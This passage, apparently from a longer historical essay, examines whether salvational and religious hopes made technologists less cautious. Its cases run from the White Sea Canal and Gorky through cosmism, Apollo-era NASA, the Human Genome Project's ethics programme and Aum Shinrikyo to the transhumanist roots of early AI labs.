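Gorky's later career suggests a much worse outcome for God-building. Between 1931 and 1933, the OGPU, the Soviet secret police, used prisoners to build the White Sea Canal, which connects the White Sea to the Baltic. Many of the prisoners were peasants and political opponents, and official propaganda said that the work would "reforge" them into good Soviet citizens. *Reading Gulag propaganda* (Young, 2015) describes the theory as a combination of re-education and hard labour with unequal rations.

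*Belomorkanal*, a history by the International Institute of Social History (IISH) in Amsterdam, recounts that 120 writers and artists visited the canal to celebrate it in a book. Gorky edited the book, published in 1934. Thirty-six writers contributed under secret police supervision, and delegates to that year's Communist Party congress received copies, as IISH reports elsewhere. One picture caption borrowed a line from Marx, "By changing nature, man changes himself," which was close to what the God-builders had hoped for in 1908.

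The people who ordered the canal had other reasons. In *The White Sea–Baltic Canal*, the historian Mikhail Morukov traces the decision through the camp administration's archives. A government report in the spring of 1930 argued that the canal would let the navy move ships from the Baltic to the northern seas without sailing round Scandinavia, increase timber exports and provide a better route to Siberia. Stalin wanted to use prison labour from the start. His ally Vyacheslav Molotov doubted that the project made economic sense, and when Stalin heard that two other senior officials wanted to halt the northern section, he wrote that it was necessary to "attack and punish them". Dissent was dangerous, but Stalin was defending a military project and his own authority.

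Baron (2001) adds in *Conflict and complicity* that the OGPU had a growing supply of prisoners to employ, because the state was forcing peasants into collective farms and arresting those who resisted. It also wanted to show that forced labour could open up remote regions cheaply. Meanwhile, Western countries were campaigning against cheap Soviet timber cut by prisoners. The historian Christopher Joyce notes that Molotov responded by insisting that prisoners work only on projects inside the country, such as the canal.

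Planners first estimated that the canal would cost 353 million roubles. The estimate had fallen to 88 million by the time the government approved the final design in July 1931, and the canal eventually cost 101 million. The OGPU saved money by reducing the depth from 18 feet to between 10 and 12, buying nothing abroad and building mostly in wood. When it found that it had too few engineers in custody, two officials suggested arresting more. Prisoners dug with hand tools and wheelbarrows for up to sixteen hours a day.

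Morukov gives 1,438 deaths for 1931, about 2 per cent of the average number of prisoners that year. This is probably too low. Baron points out that the Russian study with the same figure also gives a 6.2 per cent death rate for the region's main camp, which would mean nearly 4,500 deaths. Conditions then got worse. The monthly flour ration fell from 23.5 kilograms in 1932 to about 17 in 1933, while prisoners hurried to finish before the spring floods.

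| Period and place | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 1,438 | Camp archives, in Morukov |
| 1932–33, canal camp | 10,936 | Camp records, in Baron |
| 1931–33, canal camp and two related camps | 25,019 | Camp records, in Baron |
| Whole 21 months of construction | about 25,000 | Baron's own estimate |
| Whole project | 50,000 to 250,000 | Earlier histories, in Baron |

Baron reached his estimate by applying the canal camp's 1933 death rate of 10 per cent a year to an average workforce of 143,000. Famine made 1933 an unusually deadly year, so the method may overstate deaths during construction. But it leaves out prisoners who died later from injury or exhaustion, and Baron thinks there were many more of them. The most likely toll seems to be 12,000 to 25,000 deaths during the work, plus an unknown and possibly larger number afterwards.

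A rough comparison of death rates does not suggest that the promise of reforging made the canal deadlier. By the figures Baron cites, 10 per cent of prisoners died in 1933 in the canal camp, which had the most publicised programme of human renewal, compared with about 16 per cent in the Soviet camp system as a whole. Police records are imperfect, however, and the canal opened partway through the year. The camp had reading rooms, clubs and a theatre, but Baron considers re-education at most incidental for officials whose priorities were speed and low cost.

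Gorky praised the canal only after those deaths, so his praise cannot have caused them. He was still living abroad when Stalin's government decided to build it, and he returned for good only in May 1933, the month it opened. His old faith might explain why he was willing to praise it. In 1935 he was still enthusiastic, and McConnell quotes him as saying, "Just look at how people are being reforged here." He had also long admired Fedorov's idea that people should master nature, though he did not believe in literal immortality.

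But Gorky's beliefs had changed since Capri. In 1919 he told colleagues that humanism in the Christian sense should "go to the devil". From 1928 Stalin courted him with public honours and a Moscow residence, and he became the state's leading cultural figure. The scholar Jutta Scherrer argues that his 1934 slogan, "proletarian humanism", came directly from his defence of the labour camps. McConnell disagrees and thinks Gorky mainly wanted to win European intellectuals to the fight against fascism. In both accounts, he was serving the government's policy at the time.

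The other contributors included the critic Viktor Shklovsky and the satirist Mikhail Zoshchenko. Neither had been a God-builder, so a writer did not need Gorky's past to take part. At least one official, Edvard Gylling, the head of the Karelian government, refused to help the writers because he believed the book would give only the OGPU's side.

The canal did encourage the state to use more forced labour, but Morukov attributes this to how quickly and cheaply it was built. Ministries lost large building projects to the camps, which by the mid-1930s made up the country's biggest construction organisation. The authorities banned Gorky's book in 1937 but kept using prisoners.

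### Tsiolkovsky and the space engineers

The strongest claim for cosmism's influence is that it inspired the Soviet space programme, but Siddiqi finds almost no evidence for this. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher, showed mathematically in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could carry people into space. Many popular histories say that he got his purpose from Fedorov and passed it on to the engineers who launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space. If that is true, the hope of defeating death led people to build one of the century's most dangerous technologies.

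The story depends heavily on a supposed meeting in Moscow in the 1870s, when the teenage Tsiolkovsky used the library where Fedorov worked. The version of his autobiography published in 1939, four years after his death, says that he met Fedorov there. In the handwritten original, Tsiolkovsky says only that he noticed Fedorov, and implies that they never spoke. He mentioned Fedorov nowhere else in his writings. In 1911 he credited the French novelist Jules Verne with first making him think about space travel by rocket.

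Tsiolkovsky probably did learn about Fedorov's common task as an adult. His family told an early biographer that he had read about Fedorov in magazines. A journalist who had known him recalled that Tsiolkovsky heard of the ideas about ten years after Fedorov's book came out, which would have been more than a decade after Tsiolkovsky's own paper on rockets. Fedorov may therefore have influenced how Tsiolkovsky later justified space travel, but there is no good evidence that Fedorov gave him the idea.

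Siddiqi found no sign that the space enthusiasts of the 1920s drew on Fedorov, or that the leading rocket engineers knew even Tsiolkovsky's mystical writings. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer behind Sputnik, read and corresponded with the popular science writer Yakov Perelman. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that took Gagarin into orbit, said that one of Perelman's books had set him in the right direction. Soviet engineers had good reason to hide religious motives, but hundreds of memoirs about the programme appeared in the 1990s, many of them highly critical of the Soviet state, and none contains any hint of such a motive.

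The term "Russian cosmism" came into use only around 1970, and the philosopher Svetlana Semenova and her colleagues adopted it later that decade to revive interest in Fedorov. In the 1990s, cosmism grew into a supposed national tradition, which some modern transhumanists claim as their own. Its promoters treated similarities between thinkers' ideas as proof that one had influenced another, a mistake that Blumenberg had criticised in histories of progress.

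Tsiolkovsky hoped for something like salvation. From 1914 he published pamphlets that mixed Christianity, theosophy and evolution. He taught that death was an illusion because atoms were alive and indestructible. He also taught that humanity would leave the Earth and eventually become a kind of immortal radiation. He wanted to stop "defective" people from having children, and in 1918 he wrote that the good of every atom required the extinction of the "lowest races".

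Unlike the promise of a great reward, these beliefs could weaken caution even when the gain is small, because a person who thinks that death is unreal will see little loss in a fatal accident. Siddiqi thinks this philosophy largely explains why Tsiolkovsky showed so little sorrow when several of his children died young. But Korolev and his colleagues, not Tsiolkovsky, had to decide whether a rocket was safe enough to carry a crew, and they worked for a government that wanted to beat the United States.

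## Apollo and the Human Genome Project

Korolev's engineers left no evidence of a religious motive, but some of their American rivals spoke openly about theirs. Scialabba reports that Noble found Christians with otherworldly hopes throughout NASA and the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and read human DNA. Unlike the Saint-Simonians and the God-builders, these believers worked for agencies accountable to Congress, the courts and the press.

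### NASA's believers

Wernher von Braun built rockets for Nazi Germany, where he joined the Nazi Party and the SS, and then missiles for the US Army in Huntsville, Alabama. In the 1960s he ran NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center there, which developed the Saturn V Moon rocket. In 1959 he suggested that humanity might be destined to travel to other worlds and secure the immortality of "the life spark itself". Noble quotes this remark in *The Ascent of the Saints* (1997), the space flight section of his book. It is good evidence that von Braun had a salvational motive.

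Von Braun became religious well after he began building rockets. He told a reporter in 1968 that the significance of religion had dawned on him "rather late". In a recollection published by Wheaton College, a former NASA employee dated von Braun's conversion to 1962, though von Braun was already giving speeches about religion in 1958. Faith cannot explain why he took up rocketry, but it could have made him less careful later. In *Why I Believe in Immortality* he argued that nature transforms things and never destroys them, a belief that could weaken caution in the same way as Tsiolkovsky's faith in indestructible atoms. His colleague Ernst Stuhlinger recalled that von Braun kept faith apart from engineering and said of religious questions that it was "best not to think".

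Noble found many other believers. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator until 1965, was a Methodist lay preacher who taught that people could restore the image of God that sin had damaged. He was talking about improving one's character, not about machines, though his teaching sounds like the doctrine Noble traced back to Erigena. General John Medaris, von Braun's army commander, later became a priest. James Fletcher, a Mormon who ran NASA from 1971, called the wish to explore space "God-given". William Lucas, a Baptist lay reader who took over the Marshall center in 1974, told Noble that nonbelievers were the oddity at Huntsville.

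Most of these men were not in charge when NASA made the two decisions about danger examined below. Medaris left the army in 1960, Dryden's term ended in 1965, and Fletcher and Lucas took over later. In 1967 and 1968 James Webb led the agency, Thomas Paine became his deputy, and Robert Gilruth ran the Houston center. The historian Kendrick Oliver, in *The Apollo 8 Genesis reading and religion in the space age*, finds little evidence that strong religious convictions guided the work of any of these three. A churchgoing engineer need not see spaceflight as a means of salvation, because a Christian can expect salvation from Christ.

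The best-known religious moment in the programme came on Christmas Eve 1968, when the crew of Apollo 8 read the first ten verses of Genesis from lunar orbit. When the commander, Frank Borman, asked what he should say in the broadcast, he was told only to say "something appropriate", according to Christianity Today (2023). The idea of reading the creation story came from outside NASA. Borman asked a friend for help, and that friend asked another, whose wife, a former ballerina named Christine Laitin, suggested it.

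Madalyn Murray O'Hair, an atheist campaigner, sued NASA in August 1969 to stop religious activity in space. A court dismissed the case that December. By 1975 NASA had received more than eight million letters and signatures supporting the astronauts. Oliver thinks the astronauts' supporters feared that NASA might not be fully committed to the fight. His book on the subject called NASA's attitude "operational agnosticism", according to a review in Times Higher Education.

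### The fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in an Apollo capsule. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and toxic gases killed all three men. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and pressure from the fire held it shut. Rescuers needed nearly five minutes to remove it, and the first firemen took almost nine minutes to arrive.

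Nobody responsible for the test had classed it as hazardous, although NASA had funded research on fires in oxygen-rich cabins. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) concluded that years of success with pure oxygen had led to "overconfidence and complacency". NASA officials told the committee they believed they had eliminated every source of ignition, so they had not planned for a fire. This comes close to bias against caution, because they discounted evidence of a danger to people they wanted to protect. But the committee blamed past success, which can make anyone careless. NASA had even made one of the fatal choices partly for safety, rejecting a quick-opening hatch that might open by accident in space.

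Before the fire, Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American Aviation, which built the capsule, had complained to his superiors about poor workmanship and broken safety rules. In *An Apollo Report* (1966), he blamed many of the problems on efforts to keep to the schedule. After he leaked his criticisms to reporters, the company dismissed him on 5 January 1967, three weeks before the fire. Company officials later told Congress that about half of his charges were well-grounded. But he relied heavily on hearsay, and when he said a colleague knew the cause of the fire, the colleague denied this. *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site, says that NASA and the company took Baron's complaints more seriously than newspapers suggested.

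In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, had also led a review that severely criticised North American's management. NASA did not tell Congress about it. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review a month after the fire, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. Congress first obtained it from an unofficial source. Mondale accused NASA of deliberately misleading the committee and of being too concerned with the company's feelings. NASA testified that the problems Phillips found had not caused the fire. Two other senators doubted that the management failures would have come to light without the fire.

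Webb appointed a board to investigate on the day of the fire. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, and members of Congress criticised the lack of investigators from outside government, as *Moonport* also records. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* nevertheless called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and warned that the capsule's faults, if uncorrected, would endanger any future flight. Borman, who later read from Genesis, was one of the eight. He is only one example, but he shows that a devout man could endorse a severe judgement on safety.

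NASA then removed most of the flammable material from the capsule, designed a faster hatch and set up a flight safety office independent of the managers running the flights. Congress ordered a separate safety panel to advise the agency's head. The first crewed flight slipped from February 1967 to October 1968, and the programme's estimated cost rose by $472 million. The Senate committee wanted safety to come before target dates, though it also called the 1969 target essential to good management. NASA became more cautious after the deaths and the inquiries, and there is no sign that its staff had become less religious.

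### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

By August 1968 the lunar module, the craft for landing on the Moon, was running late. Apollo 8 was supposed to test it in Earth orbit. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft in Houston, proposed sending the crew around the Moon without it that December. No crew had yet flown in an Apollo spacecraft, and the Saturn V rocket had suffered violent vibrations and engine failures on its most recent flight.

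Low won over Gilruth, von Braun, Phillips and other managers in one day, 9 August. On 14 August they took the plan to Paine, who challenged it, then asked each of them for an opinion. *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft, records their answers. Donald Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, said the plan was the only chance of reaching the Moon before the end of 1969. Gilruth thought it carried the least risk of any Apollo plan. Von Braun said that once they had decided to put a crew on this rocket, it did not matter how far they went.

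Von Braun was right about the rocket, which would be needed only early in the journey, but distance mattered a great deal for the spacecraft. The crew could leave lunar orbit only if the spacecraft's main engine fired. George Mueller, NASA's head of human space flight, later reported to Paine that 4 of 3,200 test firings had failed, and that none of the failures involved a complete system of the current design. The crew would also have no lunar module, which the Apollo 13 astronauts used as a lifeboat two years later.

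Webb and Mueller were at a conference in Vienna. Phillips recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that Mueller was sceptical and Webb "clearly shaken" by the possible consequences of failure. Webb let the preparations go ahead but would not approve a lunar flight until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit. The test succeeded in October, but Apollo 7 used a smaller rocket and so could not show whether the Saturn V was safe.

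On 10 November NASA consulted the heads of its main contractors. Most favoured orbiting the Moon, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, but Walter Burke of McDonnell Douglas preferred to fly past it. William Bergen of North American admitted that orbit was riskier but said that repeating Apollo 7 would be "a risk with no gain". Mueller also consulted two groups of scientific advisers. *Chariots for Apollo* says both groups favoured the mission, while *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a NASA chronology, says the president's advisers liked the plan but made no firm recommendation. Paine, by then NASA's acting head, approved the mission on 11 November.

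Nobody in these accounts gave a religious reason. That alone is weak evidence, because an engineer would be unlikely to give one at a technical review. But the other reasons were strong enough to explain the decision. President Kennedy had set the goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade, and according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, intelligence reports suggested the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around it. The people who wanted to wait also had real power. Webb made his approval depend on a test, and the flight plan included points at which controllers could decide whether to continue.

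### Collins, Watson and the ethics programme

Francis Collins, a geneticist and evangelical Christian, began leading the US National Institutes of Health's part in the Human Genome Project in 1993. When scientists announced a first survey of the genome in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said that people were learning "the language in which God created life" (White House, 2000). Collins told the same gathering that it was humbling to glimpse an instruction book that only God had known before. Clinton promised new power to heal, but neither man promised an end to death or a godlike humanity in these remarks.

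The project's best-known precaution was a programme to study its ethical, legal and social implications, usually called ELSI. The idea came from James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and was not religious. A reporter's question at a press conference in October 1988 prompted him to promise part of the budget for such work. He later told the Academy of Achievement that he had said it "without thinking" and that it was probably his wisest act in a decade. Juengst (1996), who ran the NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, points out in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* that Congress had not demanded the money and was as surprised as the scientists.

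Accounts of the programme usually give its share of the budget as 3 to 5 per cent, a correct range that combines figures from two agencies. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the NIH share began at 3 per cent and reached 5 per cent in 1991, while the Department of Energy gave 3 per cent of its genome budget. A law of June 1993 required the NIH to spend at least 5 per cent. According to Juengst, the early NIH percentages applied to grant money. By the end of the 1999 financial year, the two agencies had spent about $76 million on the programme.

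This precaution therefore did not come from religion, though Watson, an unbeliever, may have had mixed motives too. He said he worried about a "genetic underclass" of people unlucky enough to inherit certain genes. Geneticists of his generation also remembered the public alarm over gene-splicing in the 1970s and had an interest in keeping public support. The lawyer Lori Andrews, who later chaired the programme's working group, reported that Watson once said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He may have been joking, and Andrews was a critic.

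The programme could study how society used genetic knowledge, but it could not examine whether the project was worth its cost. Juengst traces this limit to Watson's original conception of the programme, before Collins arrived. Collins added staff and brought in members of the public. Early in 1996, he vetoed the working group's plan for a book on genetics and behaviour. Andrews resigned in protest that February. She accused Collins's centre of interfering with the group's budget and public statements, and said he had "begun to stack" its membership. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its independence had to have limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

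The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, also asked for independence and suggested splitting the genome budget equally between the science and its social consequences. Collins and a senior Energy Department official commissioned an outside review, which recommended replacing the group, and the remaining members resigned. Dolan and colleagues write that Collins may have used the review to get rid of an inconvenient critic, or that the review may simply have moved policy advice to other bodies, including a federal committee on genetic testing. Nothing in their history suggests that Collins's faith played a part, and agency heads of any belief tend to resist advisers who spend the agency's money and contradict it in public.

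### Supervision and the cost of delay

Congress was better placed to restrain NASA than the ELSI group was to restrain the genome project, because Congress controlled NASA's money while the genome project paid for the ELSI group. Supervision made danger harder to hide, but supervisors still needed insiders to reveal it. Congress learned about the Phillips review only through a leak.

Apollo and the Human Genome Project were both supervised, so they cannot show what their believers would have done without supervision. Two decisions also cannot represent everything that NASA's religious managers did. Lucas was still running the Marshall center in January 1986, when the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing seven people. Engineers had warned about its seals in cold weather. A full account would have to include that launch and the officially atheist Soviet programme. Three months after the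 Apollo fire, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in a type of spacecraft that had failed its uncrewed tests.

Kennedy's deadline and the race with the Soviet Union made a delay of a few months seem serious. Von Braun's hope of immortality for the human race gave him no particular reason to hurry, because humans could still spread through the galaxy if they first reached the Moon in 1971 instead of 1969.

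## Aum Shinrikyo and its scientists

For most of its history, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was under little outside control, unlike NASA, whose managers Congress could question and whose budget it could cut. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed at least thirteen people and injured thousands. Several of those responsible were doctors or scientists. They believed they were saving the world, and they had already murdered people who threatened to expose them.

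### Enlightenment by training and by machine

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist who had failed the entrance examination for the University of Tokyo, opened a yoga centre in Tokyo with about fifteen followers in 1984. He promised that harsh ascetic training could lead them to *gedatsu*, a liberation from life and death that he described as absolute freedom and happiness. Shimazono (1995), in *In the Wake of Aum*, finds that until about 1988 Asahara was also optimistic about the rest of humanity. He thought enough enlightened people could prevent a nuclear war at the end of the century, and he planned model villages where they would live.

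Asahara became less hopeful as recruitment fell short of his goals. In a 1989 book he wrote that it was already too late to keep the deaths at Armageddon below a quarter of the world's population. In February 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. That spring he gathered about 1,270 people on the island of Ishigaki and, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, told them that only those who followed his teachings would survive the coming apocalypse.

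Gedatsu was also hard to recognise. People who had given up their families and savings expected quick progress but had no clear way to measure it. Aum's leaders responded with objects and rites that were supposed to speed it up. Members wore a ceramic badge said to contain Asahara's energy and used an "astral teleporter" said to carry the energy of his chanting. In September 1993 Aum introduced a cap fitted with electrodes, called the Perfect Salvation Initiation, which was supposed to transfer Asahara's brain waves to the wearer. Ota (2025) writes in *The "Mind Control Fantasy" in Japan After Aum Shinrikyo* that it was meant to mass-produce enlightened people. Members could rent one for $10,000 a month, according to Associated Press' *Sect Sold Blood, Bath Water*, or buy one for $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Sect Uses Pain to Impel Faith*. Japan's Ministry of Justice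 reports that a successor group, Aleph, kept using the cap after Asahara's execution in 2018.

The cap made sense to people who thought of the mind as a store of data. Asahara told followers to "input data" about the truth until it displaced what they had learned before, and had said in 1988 that a disciple must become "a clone of the guru". A pamphlet for new members taught them to repeat, "My doubts are illusions caused by earthly desire." This teaching treated any objection to Asahara as a fault in the person who raised it.

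Aum was only partly a techno-salvation movement. Its members relied mainly on fasting, meditation and obedience, and they valued the cap because they thought it gave them access to Asahara's mind. The devices also made money. The Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack, Aum is a shadow* gives a police figure of 430 million yen for Aum's wealth in 1989 and an estimate of 100 billion yen for 1995, though much of this wealth came from members who gave Aum everything they owned.

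### The scientists who joined

By 1995 Aum claimed about 10,000 members in Japan, of whom some 1,100 had left their families to live in its communes. Police found a list with the ages of 1,114 commune members, three-quarters of whom were in their twenties or thirties. The main accounts have no similar figure for members' degrees, so Aum's appeal to scientists cannot be measured in the way that Picon measured Saint-Simonianism's appeal to engineers. They do record the training of some leading members.

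| Member | Training | Part in Aum |
|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Astrophysics | Helped oversee the weapons programme |
| Seiichi Endo | Veterinary medicine, then virology | Led the biological work |
| Masami Tsuchiya | Organic chemistry | Led the chemical work with Endo |
| Ikuo Hayashi | Heart surgery | Doctor, and one of the subway attackers |
| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medicine | Took part in several murders |
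| Yoshinobu Aoyama | Law | Senior member, involved in Aum's crimes |
| Fumihiro Joyu | Telecommunications | Senior member, not directly involved in the violence |

Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a popular account, reports that Joyu had been working on artificial intelligence, and also gives the backgrounds of Murai and Tsuchiya. These people are well known because most of them stood trial or led the weapons work. A group that wants weapons will promote its chemists, so scientists will make up a much larger share of its leadership than of its membership.

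Aum reached educated people in ordinary ways. Asahara published books, taught yoga and told an occult magazine in 1985 that he could levitate. Murai is said to have joined after reading a leaflet. In lectures at several leading universities in late 1992, Asahara predicted that Armageddon would come by 2000 and that only people made "superhuman" by spiritual training would survive. Many of the central figures in Aum's later crimes had joined much earlier, when it was a small yoga group with no weapons.

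Former followers most often said that Asahara had drawn them in. They found him kind and thought he could explain their troubles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* describes the recruits as students and graduates, often from elite families, who wanted a more meaningful life. Some were clearly motivated by salvation. In a 1990 interview, Aoyama said that only the guru could lead people to absolute freedom and joy.

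Outsiders offered explanations for why scientists in particular joined. Ueshima suggested in *Aum reflects Japanese society in miniature* that people who reason well are quicker to see the limits of reason, as a doctor sees the limits of medicine. A psychologist told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that Aum's followers responded to pseudo-scientific phenomena as earlier believers had responded to miracles. Both ideas are plausible, but neither explains why nearly all Japanese scientists stayed away.

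The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed ten former members in depth for his book *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). He identified seven features that made Aum dangerous, one of which was its claim to absolute scientific truth and its use of technical means to transform disciples. Introvigne values that analysis in *Killing Fields* but points out that Lifton did not speak Japanese. *An unnerving glance into the abyss* (The Japan Times, 1999) adds that he relied heavily on published work. Another limitation is that all ten interviewees had left the movement. Defendants also had a reason to stress Asahara's hold over them, because it made them look less guilty.

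Introvigne also distinguishes Lifton's view from the popular theory of brainwashing. He reads Lifton as implying that people convert mainly because they already have a real interest in the ideology. Ota's evidence supports this, since Aum's deliberate attempts to control minds injured people and failed. If so, the people who joined Aum were those who already wanted the salvation it promised, before anyone put pressure on them.

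### From a hidden death to murder

In autumn 1988 Asahara, frustrated by his disciples' slow progress, began having them beaten. A follower named Terayuki Majima then died during ascetic exercises Asahara had ordered. The leaders hid the death because a scandal would have damaged the movement. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped to hide it, lost his faith and decided to leave and tell the public. In February 1989 a group of followers killed him on Asahara's orders.

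That summer the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto began representing families whose relatives had left them to join the communes. In November 1989 Aum members killed him, his wife and their infant son on Asahara's orders. Many people suspected Aum at once, but its leaders denied everything, and the police did not learn the truth until members confessed in 1995.

Aum began imprisoning large numbers of its members only later. Solitary confinement had been part of its training since 1987, when Asahara adapted it from a Tibetan practice, but Shimazono found no reports before 1993 of members being locked up for trying to quit. By 1994 leaders were holding such members in small cells for long periods and calling it ascetic practice. They also kidnapped people who had escaped, and could see this as a rescue because they believed that anyone living in the outside world would spend aeons in hell. Practical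 pressures mattered too, because more people had been leaving the communes since 1991 and few were replacing them.

In January 1994 Kotaro Ochida, a pharmacist who had left Aum, came back to rescue a sick woman with the help of her son, who was also a member. According to the website Apologetics Index, Asahara forced the son to kill Ochida by threatening to have him killed too. In early 1995 Aum's doctors killed Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister was a follower, by giving him an overdose of a sedative during an interrogation.

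Asahara justified the murders with the doctrine of *poa*, a Tibetan Buddhist term for guiding a dead person's spirit to a better rebirth. He had performed *poa* rituals for members and their relatives. When Taguchi threatened to speak out, Asahara extended the idea to the living. He argued that Taguchi would earn terrible karma by damaging the truth, so killing him first would spare him ages in hell. Since Aum taught that everyone outside it was accumulating bad karma, the same reasoning could apply to anyone in Japan.

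Tsiolkovsky believed that death was an illusion, but poa went further and treated a death as a gain for the victim. No estimate of casualties could therefore give a sincere believer a reason to stop. Nakagawa, a doctor, said he had felt elated when he was chosen to help kill Sakamoto, because he took it as recognition of his spiritual progress.

But Asahara worked out the doctrine of poa when he had a death to hide and a witness who was about to talk, and a gangster with no religion might have given the same order. His later targets also suggest self-protection. In June 1994 Aum released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, targeting judges who were handling a case against it, and killed seven people. The subway attack was most likely an attempt to disrupt police raids that Asahara knew were coming. Fear of the law explains the timing and the targets fairly well. Poa helps explain why someone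 like Nakagawa agreed to kill, though Ochida's killer had to be threatened with death.

Japanese courts convicted more than a hundred members. Asahara blamed his disciples, but the courts sentenced him and twelve others to death, and the state executed all thirteen in July 2018.

### How mistakes went uncorrected

The best evidence on the weapons programmes comes from the prisoners who ran them. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and their colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the attacks. Other followers staffed the facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making. Even some senior members seem not to have known how far the weapons work went. This secrecy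 kept out almost everyone who might have raised moral objections or noticed a technical error.

Those who did know had reasons to report success. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) says that leaders often exaggerated the progress of their projects to win Asahara's favour. Senior disciples were rivals, and some sought his favour by proposing people to kill. Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained in viruses, but the work required experience with bacteria. Tests and an accident involving a member indicated that one product was harmless, but the group still tried to use it in attacks. The former leaders' accounts stress ambition more than fear, but everyone in the inner circle knew what had happened to Taguchi, and this may well have discouraged frank reports.

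Telling Asahara that something would not work made little difference. When he ordered Hayashi to find a way to erase memories, Hayashi replied that even the CIA had failed. Asahara called him naive and said he believed only what he had verified himself. From July 1994, the medical team gave members electric shocks to try to erase their memories. After Aum's biological weapons had failed repeatedly, Asahara concluded that American warnings about such weapons were a trick to mislead groups like his. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes many of Aum's engineering failures to "unchecked fantastical thinking" and a capricious leadership.

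These habits were biases, because Asahara and his disciples discounted evidence that mattered to their aims. A group that listened to its experts might have killed many more people. Asahara did respond to the police. After officers arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, Aum dismantled its weapons facilities for fear of a raid, and similar scares interrupted the work several times. Danzig's team nevertheless judged the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax".

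### Aum as a model for other organisations

Few organisations resemble Aum in the ways that mattered most. Asahara claimed absolute truth, controlled hundreds of followers directly and cut them off from their families, whereas an AI company's engineers go home at night, read the news and can take a job with a competitor. Most importantly, Asahara intended to kill people, so calls for caution would hardly have applied to him. The worry about AI builders is that they will cause harm they would have liked to avoid.

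Governments have drawn overly broad lessons from this case. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes how American officials concluded after 1995 that future terrorism would be chemical or biological, indiscriminate and religious. Specialists later debated whether this conclusion had led officials to neglect conventional methods before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In Japan, journalists spent years looking for the "next Aum" among groups that showed no violent tendencies. Shimazono notes that several of Aum's contemporaries also combined worship of a leader with prophecies of the end, but these groups did not turn to mass violence. Hopes of salvation like Aum's are therefore common and very rarely lead to such violence.

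Some features of Aum's recruitment could still apply to a laboratory or a company. Early recruits joined a hopeful group whose aims changed as they rose in rank, so a benign reason for joining is weak evidence of what someone will later accept. Rank also attracted members, as it had attracted the Saint-Simonian engineers. In 1994 Asahara organised the movement as a government with 22 ministries, each headed by a senior disciple. The heavy demands on members put off most young Japanese and left a small core of unusually devoted people. A mission could have a milder effect like this if sceptics never apply, even in a firm that pays well and lets anyone resign.

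Members who had committed crimes found it dangerous to leave, apart from any psychological effect of the sacrifices they had made or of failed prophecy. Most members had committed no crimes, and 80 to 90 per cent of them left after the arrests and confessions of 1995. Public hostility must have driven some out, but the exodus suggests that many had never accepted the killing and left once they knew about it and were free to go.

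## From transhumanism to the first AI labs

The people who first planned to build superintelligence met through books, a mailing list and conferences. Unlike Aum's members, who gave up their savings and their families and in some cases could not get out, they could drop out whenever they lost interest. Many were transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Some wanted a superhuman mind as soon as possible, and the first organised warnings about such a mind came from the same small circle.

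### Moravec, Kurzweil and the Extropians

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence and that people would upload their minds, copying them into machines so that they could live for ever as software. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) explains that Moravec also expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Fedorov had wanted to collect the scattered particles of the dead, but Moravec thought that a person was a pattern in the brain, so a good enough copy of the pattern would be enough.

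The inventor Ray Kurzweil took similar ideas to a much larger public in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that technology improves exponentially and would soon bring about the singularity, a term the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already popularised. In *The Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also asked whether anyone could prevent or at least guide this.

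The Extropians turned these ideas into a community. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, naming it after the opposite of entropy, which is the tendency of things to run down. An institute and an email list followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote to the list in the 1990s. Geraci finds that transhumanist groups, including the Extropians' institute, drew openly on the ideas that Moravec and Kurzweil promoted, though they also had other sources.

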